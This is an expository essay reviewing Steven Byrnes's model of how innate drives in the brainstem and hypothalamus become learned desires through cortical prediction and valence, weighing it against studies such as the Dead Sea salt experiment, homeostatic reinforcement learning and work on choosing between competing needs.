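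This is hard to reconcile with an auditory cortex that has a fixed, innate program for hearing. It fits a cortex that runs a general learning algorithm, but also one with some innate wiring that works for either sense.

### Organization before experience

In *Receptive fields of cells in striate cortex of very young, visually inexperienced kittens* (1963), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of kittens that had never seen patterns. Some cells were already useful feature detectors that responded best to lines at particular angles, so the visual cortex does not seem to start from scratch.

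The neuroscientist in the comments raised this problem, and Byrnes asked whether it would still hold without **retinal waves**, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open. Neighbouring cells fire together during a wave, much as they do when an edge moves across a scene, so a learning algorithm could use the waves as practice data. The neuroscientist replied that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as having no eyes. One strain of mice, whose waves are less coordinated in space and time, has abnormal visual responses and fails to follow moving stripes.

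Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that shortly before a mouse opens its eyes, retinal waves tend to move in the same direction across the retina that scenery will when the mouse runs forward.

Byrnes can fairly count this as learning. But the animal inherits the training data along with the algorithm, so its cortex begins with some knowledge that evolution chose. "Learning from scratch" and "trained in advance by evolution" can therefore describe the same visual cortex, depending on whether the description starts before or after the waves.

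Some organized neural activity arises without input from the senses. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025), van der Molen and colleagues recorded from organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids had no eyes, ears or body, yet some of their neurons repeatedly fired in a consistent order. Neurons in slices of cortex from newborn mice did the same, but neurons that had been separated and then grown in a dish did not. The team concluded that development, not experience, sets up the sequences.

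This shows that the young cortex is not a random tangle. But Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch requires only that early outputs be of no use to the animal, and nobody has shown that these sequences are useful for anything. They might make later learning faster, but that would not give the cortex innate knowledge of hawks or faces.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador argues more broadly that animals learn too quickly, and do too much soon after birth, for learning to explain most of their behaviour. A foal walks within hours, and a spider can hunt without being taught. He argues that innate wiring accounts for much of what animals do and also lets them learn quickly.

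Zador also explains why the genome cannot list that wiring. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying which neuron a connection goes to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain.

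The calculation rules out an arbitrary blueprint but doesn't show how much the compact rules achieve. They might only build repeated circuits that learn, as Byrnes believes, or they might also give those circuits useful initial connection strengths. Byrnes can attribute the foal's first steps to its brainstem and spinal cord. The point about learning speed is harder for him to dismiss, although an algorithm suited to the world can learn quickly without that head start.

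### What "initialized" means in a growing brain

Engineers fill an artificial network with random numbers before training it, so its learning has a clear starting point. The neuroscientist asked Byrnes whether the equivalent point in a brain is when the first connections form, when the brain prunes its surplus connections, when the senses begin to send signals, or at birth. Because the brain grows its wiring and refines it at the same time, the neuroscientist thought the line between growth and refinement was partly a matter of taste.

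Byrnes answered by asking instead whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This test avoids having to pick a date, and it suits his purpose because he wants to know what people would have to write to build a brain-like AI.

The neuroscientist agreed that such a program could end up in much the same state as a brain, but expected it to need a great deal of innate design. Byrnes accepts that some of this design could go into the learning rule and the layout. They still disagree about whether any of it has to go into the starting connections. The neuroscientist also said that Byrnes had skipped a step, because nobody has built the proposed system and shown that it can do what a mind does.

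That gap matters because Byrnes's confidence rests mostly on how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain and behaviour. A restrictive assumption that keeps producing good explanations deserves some credit. But Byrnes chooses the facts, devises the explanations and judges them himself, so outsiders have less reason to be impressed than he does.

We can be fairly confident that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great deal of innate machinery, and that experience strongly influences what a patch of cortex ends up doing. The stronger claim that the whole cortex is useless until it learns is still unsettled, and may be true of only some areas. Most of the experiments concern vision and movement. An innate edge detector would be inherited knowledge in the cortex, but it would not make the animal want anything. Innate preferences in the cortex would be stronger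 evidence against the division between knowing and caring, but these experiments were not designed to find them.

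## How an innate drive becomes a desire

Adults want things that genes could not specify, such as a particular cake from a particular bakery. If the cortex starts out with no preferences, these wants must come from somewhere else, and Byrnes traces all of them to innate drives. A drive responds to something the Steering Subsystem can detect on its own, such as sugar on the tongue or a drop in body temperature, while a desire is for something the brain represents only as a concept in its learned world model. His account of how drives become desires builds on established work on dopamine and reward, but he presents most of it as his own belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

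### How a thought earns its place

Byrnes's **Thought Generator** is the system, roughly the cortex, that produces thoughts and plans from the world model. He uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, so seeing a chair, remembering a holiday and deciding to stand up all count. The senses and the world model limit what a person can think. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but cannot believe that they are doing it right now.

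The Thought Assessors then make predictions from the thought. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and that each learns to predict a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another the release of cortisol, a stress hormone. They can use any activity in the cortex as evidence, including a plan the person has not yet carried out.

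Byrnes calls the whole set of predictions the **scorecard**. It is his solution to the problem that genes cannot point to a learned concept. Genes can connect a cluster of cells to the circuit for crying. If those cells learn from experience which thoughts come before tears, the thought of kittens shivering in the rain will eventually activate them.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information of its own, such as pain, blood sugar and the sight of a snake. Its innate circuits release hormones, trigger reflexes and set the **valence**, a single signal for whether the current thought is good or bad overall. A thought with positive valence grows stronger, stays in mind and can move the muscles, while one with negative valence fades and the cortex produces another.

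Byrnes illustrates this with a fish that is swimming left toward its cave when it sees a path on the right to a reef where it often feeds. The thought of going to the reef briefly replaces the thought of going to the cave. If the reef thought has a lower valence, the cave thought returns and the fish keeps swimming left, perhaps after a slight twitch to the right. The fish is invented, but Byrnes cites hippocampal recordings that suggest rats at a fork in a maze imagine one route and then the other.

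Both learned parts then change. Each Thought Assessor compares its prediction with the signal that arrives a fraction of a second later and adjusts its future predictions toward that signal. The Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with high valence. It also improves its world model by predicting the next sensory input, which requires no reward because the input that arrives shows whether the prediction was right. In this model, knowledge and motivation are learned from different signals, though valence still affects what a person chooses to look at and therefore what they learn.

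### Accepting the learned estimate or overriding it

One of the Thought Assessors predicts valence itself. Its prediction matters most when the Steering Subsystem has little other information, as in Byrnes's example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. The sweater feels good once it is on, but the walk takes about 30 seconds and nothing pleasant happens on the way, so something has to keep the person motivated until then.

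Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem has two modes. In the **accept mode**, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", it uses the learned estimate as the actual valence. The estimate is high because sweaters have been pleasant before, so the thought of fetching one persists as the person climbs the stairs. In the **override mode**, innate circuits set the valence regardless of the estimate, as they do when the person puts on the sweater or stubs a toe.

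Valence therefore resembles a value function in the accept mode and a reward in the override mode. The modes apply to each signal separately, so the brain might accept a learned estimate of valence while overriding a prediction of goosebumps. Byrnes expects real circuits to blend the two sources instead of switching completely between them.

In the accept mode, a prediction can sustain itself because the Thought Assessor's output comes back as its own training signal. As long as the situation and the thought stay the same, there is no error to learn from. Byrnes uses this to explain a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a boy. A drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not come back. On Byrnes's reading, the learned prediction of danger sustained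 the fear until an innate circuit overrode it after a long alarm in which nothing happened. The override produced an error, and the prediction changed. The anecdote cannot test this explanation, but it illustrates an unusual feature of the model, in which the fear predictor learns nothing from waiting until an override occurs.

In reply to a reader, Byrnes agreed that in the accept mode, basically all the information that guides the choice of thoughts comes from the learned predictors. So although desires originate in innate drives, learned estimates may determine many of an adult's moment-to-moment choices. This makes it harder to say where in the brain caring takes place.

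### From the first bite to a plan

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake of sponge, cream and marzipan. Before his first bite, he might have said and believed that it would be delicious. But his Thought Assessors had not yet been trained on it and predicted only a mild reaction.

When Byrnes bit into the prinsesstårta, innate circuits in his brainstem responded to the taste with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive valence. The Thought Assessors had predicted too weak a response, so they strengthened their response to whatever the cortex was representing at that moment, including the concept of eating prinsesstårta. Afterwards, the concept alone could raise the predicted valence. The innate drive still concerned only things like taste, but Byrnes now had a desire for a particular cake.

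The credit goes to whatever thought is active, so it can go to the wrong one. Byrnes borrows an example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and realized later that evening she was coming down with flu.

Two years after his first slice, Byrnes remembers the cake. An idle thought about it has a slightly positive valence. The valence is higher when he thinks of a way to get some, higher still when he decides to get it, and highest when a forkful is on its way to his mouth. Byrnes thinks the Thought Assessors learn this general pattern early in life, because people often think idly about a thing before they plan to get it, and plan before they get it. Each thought that brings him closer to the cake therefore has a higher valence and replaces the one before it, while going back to daydreaming lowers the valence. This might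 lead someone to call a bakery or, in Byrnes's case, to drop hints to his family before his birthday.

This is the vaguest part of the account. A reader, Eli Tyre, pointed out that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it more strongly than searching a map for a cash machine in order to buy eggs to bake one, even though the search is more likely to lead to cake. If the Thought Assessors responded only to how active the concept was, people would daydream instead of going to the shop. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell the two apart, and that the Thought Assessors could learn to use it. He has since rewritten the passage to avoid saying what the signal is. His reply is fair, but it leaves a gap in the explanation of how liking something turns into planning to get it.

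The body's present state can also interfere with a plan for the future. If Byrnes feels sick while ordering a cake for next week, one Thought Assessor weakly predicts that ordering it will lead to eating. The Steering Subsystem lowers the valence in response to that prediction and the nausea, even though he knows he will be well by the time the cake arrives. He can still place the order if the learned estimate of valence is high enough, or if he thinks about it differently, for example as what a sensible person would do.

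### The same process in numbers

The standard rule for learning from reward-prediction errors shows how value can move from a reward back to the steps that lead to it. In shorter notation, it reads:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward for the current step and V′ is the value of the next step. Suppose getting cake takes three steps: plan, buy and eat. Only eating brings a reward, which is 1. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount γ is 1, and all the values start at 0.

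On the first run, the values of planning and buying do not change, because the steps that follow them, buying and eating, are still worth 0. Eating brings the reward, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5(1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second run, eating is already worth 0.5, so the value of buying rises to 0.25. The value of planning stays at 0 until the third run, when it rises to half of 0.25, or 0.125.

| Values after | Plan | Buy | Eat |
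|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Run 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Run 10 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Buying a cake brings no reward of its own, but after ten runs it is worth almost as much as eating one. If the bakery then switched to a disgusting recipe, the value of buying would stay high until several bad cakes lowered it.

Byrnes describes something similar with his first smartphone. At first, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. Later he found himself reaching for it without knowing why, because the action itself had acquired a positive valence. He concludes that the brain has no built-in distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else.

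### Where Byrnes departs from the textbook rule

In the table, value moves back only one step per run. Byrnes imagines a prediction that looks about 0.3 seconds ahead. If each step covered that much time, a person would have to take roughly ten million holidays before learning to plan one a month in advance.

His answer is that some concepts stay active throughout a plan. Suppose the concept "I'm getting cake" is active during planning, buying and eating, and the value estimate depends on that concept alone. The first bite then raises the value of all three steps to 0.5 at once. AI systems that estimate value with a neural network can benefit in the same way, so this differs from tabular reinforcement learning more than from reinforcement learning in general.

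More fundamentally, the textbook value predicts the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount for distant ones, while the value in Byrnes's model predicts roughly the valence at the next override. The cake example has only one reward, so both models give the same numbers. But if a coffee worth 0.5 always followed the cake, the value of eating the cake would approach 1.5 in the textbook model and still approach 1 in Byrnes's.

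Byrnes prefers his version partly because people do not seem to add up experiences over time. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. But if a plan's value depended only on the next override, a faintly pleasant smell at the bakery door could set the value of the whole trip, and the cake would hardly count. He thinks the brain's real rule is much closer to his version, though not exactly the same. In his account, explicit thought covers longer periods. A person who knows that eating a jelly bean today will cause a monster to bite off their arm tomorrow can think about tomorrow now, which gives the whole plan a negative valence.

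In Byrnes's model, rewards depend partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas textbook rewards usually depend only on the situation and the action. Someone alone in bed can remember a joke, laugh and enjoy it, although nothing around them has changed. Learning can also pause. If an alarm interrupts someone's algebra, the interruption isn't evidence about whether taking a square root was a good idea, so Byrnes thinks the brain skips the learning update.

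Finally, the textbook rule stores a single number for each situation, while the scorecard has many entries. A single number doesn't record why something was good or bad, and the reason matters when the animal's needs change.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when rats suddenly need something they have learned to avoid. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a few seconds later the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats could neither earn the liquids nor avoid them.

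After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that strong salt would now taste good.

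The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so they had not become more excited by levers in general. Later that day, they tasted the strong solution again and made licking movements that indicate pleasure about 40 times as often as before. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

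The textbook rule cannot produce this result by itself. Under that rule, the salt lever's learned value would stay at −1 until the rats had experienced something in their new state, so they should stay away from it at first. *Reward Bases* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes that an animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, then weights these values by its current needs.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains the result as an override. When the lever appears, the learned estimate of valence is still negative, but another Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that imminent salt is good when the body lacks it, so it issues a positive valence despite the negative estimate. In a rat with normal salt levels, the same prediction does not trigger the rule.

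The experiment is strong evidence that the rats had learned more than just that the lever was bad. They must also have linked the lever to saltiness, in a form that could guide them immediately in a new bodily state. The experiment does not show that the hypothalamus or brainstem overrode a learned estimate, because Robinson and Berridge did not compare such an estimate with a final valence inside the brain.

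They have an explanation of their own, based on a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

motivation now = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ represents the current state of the brain's reward circuits. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −1, nothing of value follows the cue, and salt deficiency raises log κ to 2. The lever's pull on the animal then becomes −1 + 2 = +1, without any new learning.

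This calculation shows that κ cannot be the same for every cue. The third lever had a learned value of about 0, so a general increase of 2 would have made it more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored it. Robinson and Berridge accept that the change depends on a memory of saltiness itself, which brings their explanation close to Byrnes's. In their explanation, the body's state transforms the learned value as the reward circuits calculate the cue's appeal, whereas in his, an innate circuit replaces the learned estimate with a different one.

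In a separate group of rats, salt deficiency and the salt lever together produced the largest increase in a marker of recent neural activity in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. This fits Robinson and Berridge's account, but it does not rule out Byrnes's, because he places some of the predictors of bodily signals in the same area and so would also expect activity there.

A third explanation doesn't require an override. Byrnes suggests that the rats may have occasionally run slightly short of salt while growing up, and that some of their ordinary food may have tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salty food is good when they were short of salt, and then generalized to the strong solution. He considers this less likely because of other experiments, but thinks it is worth checking.

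### Why rats sometimes fail to adjust

Other experiments found that rats do not adjust so readily. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that neither gave a reward. The rats did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

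Byrnes suggests that the difference is mainly timing. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas the rats in the other experiment had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of particular bodily events weaken when the event is a few seconds or a few extra steps away, while the learned estimate of valence extends much further ahead. If so, a rat standing at the lever has a general sense that pressing it is good, but its Steering Subsystem receives no prediction that a drink is coming.

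An early result by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. The smell of food behind the flap might have explained the difference, but later experiments that separated the steps more carefully also found that behavior adjusted more easily when its consequences were immediate than when they were distant.

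Dickinson noticed the same effect in himself on holiday in Sicily. One afternoon he ate watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes first saw this as a clear example of a prediction that works only at close range. In January 2026, he added that he had oversimplified, because after that second encounter with the fruit, the mere idea of watermelon could presumably make Dickinson feel sick. So at least in humans, some bodily predictions reach further ahead than Byrnes's original explanation allowed.

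Robinson and Berridge point to earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats also failed to choose actions that had earned them salt. This counts against the simpler explanation that evolution gave salt special treatment because a lack of it can kill. It favours Byrnes's emphasis on how close the cue is to the outcome, although it could also mean that cues and actions depend on different kinds of learning.

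### Established findings and Byrnes's conjectures

Neuroscientists linked motivation to bodily needs long before Byrnes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current state. For example, a sign of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

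Researchers have since found the same dependence in dopamine. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens fell for whichever the rats had just had enough of, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) found that squirts of salt solution led to appetitive behaviour only in salt-deprived rats, and that dopamine release was similar. As the rats satisfied their need, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before the behaviour did.

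These studies show that bodily needs quickly change the signals that guide behaviour, but not where in the brain the change begins. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) notes that a need for salt alters responses to its taste in the lower brainstem, the striatum and the dopamine system. These areas span both of Byrnes's subsystems, so an innate circuit could be overriding a learned estimate, or the learned values could be changing directly.

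The scorecard is more speculative. It requires many small groups of cells in the amygdala and nearby areas, each with its own innate connections to the Steering Subsystem and its own training signal. Byrnes cites a 2023 study of two groups of amygdala cells that have different embryonic origins, respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. That is encouraging, but he has dozens or hundreds of groups in mind, and he admits that he has no very solid evidence for the rest. He has also revised the proposed anatomy several times since 2022.

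The two modes are also conjecture, based on a simplified circuit that Byrnes has worked through in his head but not simulated. Recording brain cells during the salt experiment could test them. If Byrnes is right, when the lever first reappears to a salt-deprived rat, the cells that carry the learned estimate of valence should still signal that the lever is bad, even though the final valence is already positive.

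## Many innate drives or one objective

The rats in the salt experiment had one urgent need, but animals usually have several at once. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and lonely has only one body to act with. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem contains a long list of innate drives, but a single signal, valence, determines which thought persists. One could easily conclude from this that the brain has an objective, as AlphaZero does.

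That step combines three claims: that the brain has many innate drives, that it reduces them to one signal, and that this signal amounts to one goal. The evidence is very good for many drives but mixed for a single signal. Even if both claims are right, the brain may not have one goal.

### Cells for particular needs

The arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, contains one group of neurons that promotes eating and another that suppresses it. Cells in a thin strip of tissue at the front of the hypothalamus help produce thirst when the blood gets too concentrated. Other hypothalamic cells promote the care of pups, and others trigger attacks. Chen and Macosko list groups of cells in the rodent Steering Subsystem that produce thirst, itch, nausea or air hunger when researchers stimulate them. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity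 during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus.

The need for company also has its own cells. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister afterwards. After five days alone, an hour together satisfied the need, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

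The team recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when company arrived, and a second group did the opposite. The team then used light to switch on the first group, the "isolation" neurons, in mice that already had company. These mice sought more contact and avoided a chamber where they received the stimulation, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Switching the same neurons off in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. Stimulating the second group, the "reunion" neurons, also reduced interest in company, but mice preferred the chamber where they received that stimulation.

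The circuit detects company mainly by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, needed company as much as mice housed alone. After isolated mice ran through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, they sought less contact with their sisters, but a bare tunnel had no such effect. So the innate drive seems to respond to a rough physical sign of company that cloth can partly imitate. A mouse may well be able to tell its sister from a tunnel, but that knowledge would have to come from another part of its brain.

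Liu and colleagues also stimulated two of the pathways that leave the isolation neurons. Stimulating the pathway to the habenula made mice avoid the place where it happened, without changing how much they ate or socialized. Stimulating the pathway to the arcuate nucleus made them eat less, without any sign that they disliked it. Loneliness can therefore suppress hunger through a direct connection between the two drives, so if the brain does add its drives together, they have already affected one another.

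### How one total can divide an animal's time

Byrnes argues for a single signal because the brain has to choose between actions. Someone deciding between the couch and the gym will end up doing one or the other, so the brain has to weigh every consideration for and against each. Byrnes says that combining these considerations into one signal is the only way he has heard of to do this that makes sense to him. He suspects that even bacteria do something similar, though he describes this as speculation. Many bacteria swim straight for a while and then tumble into a random new direction, tumbling less often when conditions are improving. Byrnes cannot see how a bacterium could seek food and avoid toxins this way without a combined measure of how well it is doing.

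One might expect an animal with a single total to pursue its strongest drive and neglect the others. Byrnes answers with an example in which

reward = log(eating) + log(social status)

Suppose a person has ten hours to divide between eating and status, and each hour adds one unit of whichever they spend it on. Nine hours of eating and one of status give log 9 + log 1 ≈ 2.2, using natural logarithms. Five hours of each give log 5 + log 5 ≈ 3.2, the highest possible total. The logarithm makes each extra hour worth less than the one before. Going from one hour to two adds 0.69, but going from eight to nine adds only 0.12. If status counted twice as much as eating, the best division would be six hours and 40 minutes for status and three hours and 20 minutes for eating.

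Without the logarithms, all ten hours should go to eating. If an hour of eating is always worth 3 and an hour of status is always worth 2, ten hours of eating give a total of 30, while five hours of each give only 25.

People who maximise a single total can still divide their time among food, friends and work if each drive has diminishing returns, so this behaviour does not show that they have several separate objectives. The logarithm is only an illustration, however. It falls to minus infinity as the time spent on a drive approaches zero, so someone maximising that total would never give up a drive completely, as a hunger striker does.

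### Reward as a fall in need

Byrnes's formula does not include the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of bodily needs. They treat each need as a distance from a **set point**, which is the level the body tries to maintain, and combine the distances into one quantity called drive:

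D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of something such as glucose or water, and h*ᵢ is its set point. The exponents n and m control how quickly drive grows as a need gets worse. The reward for an outcome K is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and hunger is the only need. Drive is then the square of the food deficit. The table shows the value of a 2-unit meal to animals at different levels of hunger.

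| Food deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth nine times as much to the hungriest animal as to one that is nearly full, and it is mildly punishing to an animal that has already reached its set point. The meal is worth more to hungrier animals because n is larger than m. If n and m were equal, it would be worth 2 in each of the first three rows.

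In the formula, one need can also reduce the reward for satisfying another. With a food deficit of 4 and no thirst, the meal gives a reward of 12. If the animal also has a water deficit of 6, the meal reduces drive only from about 39.4 to 36.2, a reward of about 3. Two units of water would give a reward of about 17. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

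They prove that if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. This fails without discounting. Suppose an animal starts with a deficit of 3, eats until it has none, and then returns to 3. It earns a reward of 9 and then loses 9. A second animal goes from a deficit of 3 to a dangerous 9 and back, so it loses 72 and then earns 72. Both totals are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first animal's total is 0.9 and the second's is −7.2.

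This is the best case for treating a collection of drives as one objective. The value of food changes from hour to hour, but the function D and the animal's goal of a stable body stay the same.

However, a brain that learns this way may not pursue a stable body exactly. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. They infer that the brain estimates how much an outcome will reduce a need from its taste and feel, since the real effect comes too late. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. The reward function may have evolved to keep the body stable, but the animal learns from a rough estimate of that effect. Curiosity and social status also have no obvious set point.

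### Hungry and thirsty at once

If the brain compares needs on a single scale, its choices should change as the needs change. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested this in mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse had two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When it smelled a particular odour, it received a drop from whichever spout it licked first. It could make hundreds of these choices in a session.

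The team considered three simple strategies for a mouse: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, choosing at random, or always serving the greater need. A mouse using the last strategy would begin to alternate once its needs were about equal, because consuming either food or water would make the other more valuable. Keramati and Gutkin's formula implies the same alternation for an animal that always takes the more rewarding option.

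The mice instead chose food many times in a row, switched suddenly to water, stayed with that for a while, and switched back. Even when the two needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The run lengths fitted a process in which each run had about a 6% chance of ending after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. Relative need affected the odds of choosing food or water, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

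Richman and colleagues then used light to activate thirst neurons in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. This sometimes made them switch from food to water and sometimes had no visible effect. After a switch, the mice often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Recordings from across the brain suggested why. In the second before the odour arrived, about 20% of the recorded neurons already carried information about whether the mouse would choose food or water. They were spread across the hypothalamus, midbrain, striatum and frontal cortex, and those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of it than those in the cortex. In the paper's model, the brain's state is like a ball moving randomly over a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. Greater thirst deepens the water hollow, which makes the ball more likely to end up there and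 stay, but the ball still crosses between the hollows at random times.

These results are hard to reconcile with a mouse that compares its needs at every choice, but they are less of a problem for the idea that it learns from a single reward signal. Both spouts remained available until the mouse was full, so it would have lost very little by taking 16 drops of food before any water. Byrnes's model is also consistent with the runs, because a thought with positive valence tends to stay in place, but the model does not predict how long the runs should last.

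The recordings raise a bigger problem for the idea of a goal module, because neurons in both of Byrnes's subsystems carried the mouse's current goal. Richman and colleagues sampled only a small part of the brain, so they may have missed a region that controls switches between goals, but their model reproduced the mice's behaviour without one.

### One learner for each need

An animal could also keep its drives separate while it learns and combine them only when it acts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation to compare this arrangement with a single learner. An agent moved around a grid where four resources were concentrated in different places. It had to maintain four internal levels, each of which fell steadily unless the agent found the matching resource.

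One version had a single neural network that learned from a combined reward, which the team calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other had four smaller networks, and each learned from a reward based on one of the needs. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total.

The single learner did best after a long initial period of random moves, while the four separate learners did about as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because each learner is taken to new places whenever another need is more pressing, and so explores without being programmed to. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, far above its set point of 5. The single learner then had trouble meeting the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the separate learners were almost unaffected. A follow-up, *Having multiple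 selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that separate learners also coped better as the number of needs increased.

These are simulations in simple worlds, so they show that separate learners can have advantages but not that brains use them. Each learner has its own reward, but the learners' values still have to be on a common scale when the agent acts. Each learner assigns a value to every possible move, and the agent adds up these values and picks the move with the highest total. For example, if the food learner gives 5 to moving left and 1 to moving right, and the water learner gives 0 and 3, the agent moves left because the total for left is 5 and the total for right is 4.

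Byrnes's model lies somewhere between the two, because it has many separate Thought Assessors but only one valence. He has said that one could call a predictor of food an independent value system "of sorts", though he thinks the description is misleading in some ways.

### Whether the brain puts a price on each option

Many neuroscientists who study economic choice, including Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, hold that the brain compares options in a **common currency**. On this view, it values an apple and an orange on one internal scale and picks the one with the higher value. These values also have to reflect drawbacks such as effort and delay. The main evidence is that activity in several brain areas rises and falls with how much a person or animal seems to value an option. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is the best-known of these areas.

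Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not work out such values for most choices. They agree that people can put a price on things when necessary, but think people usually rely on something simpler. Someone choosing an apartment might compare the rents and look at other features only if the rents are similar. When people in experiments can choose which information to see, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which is an odd way to calculate a total for each option.

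Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from brain recordings. In an early study of monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference between two options than a separate value for each. Some later studies found responses that varied less with the alternative, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence suggests that the responses depend on it. They propose testing whether the neurons respond to two signals that each predict 0.1 ml of juice in the same way as to one signal that predicts 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had done this.

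Animals can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have already experienced the rewards, as Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports a similar result for one part of the area, although reviewers of an early version doubted that the inactivation had worked. These findings count against the orbitofrontal cortex as the one place where the brain assigns values to options, but the brain could assign them elsewhere.

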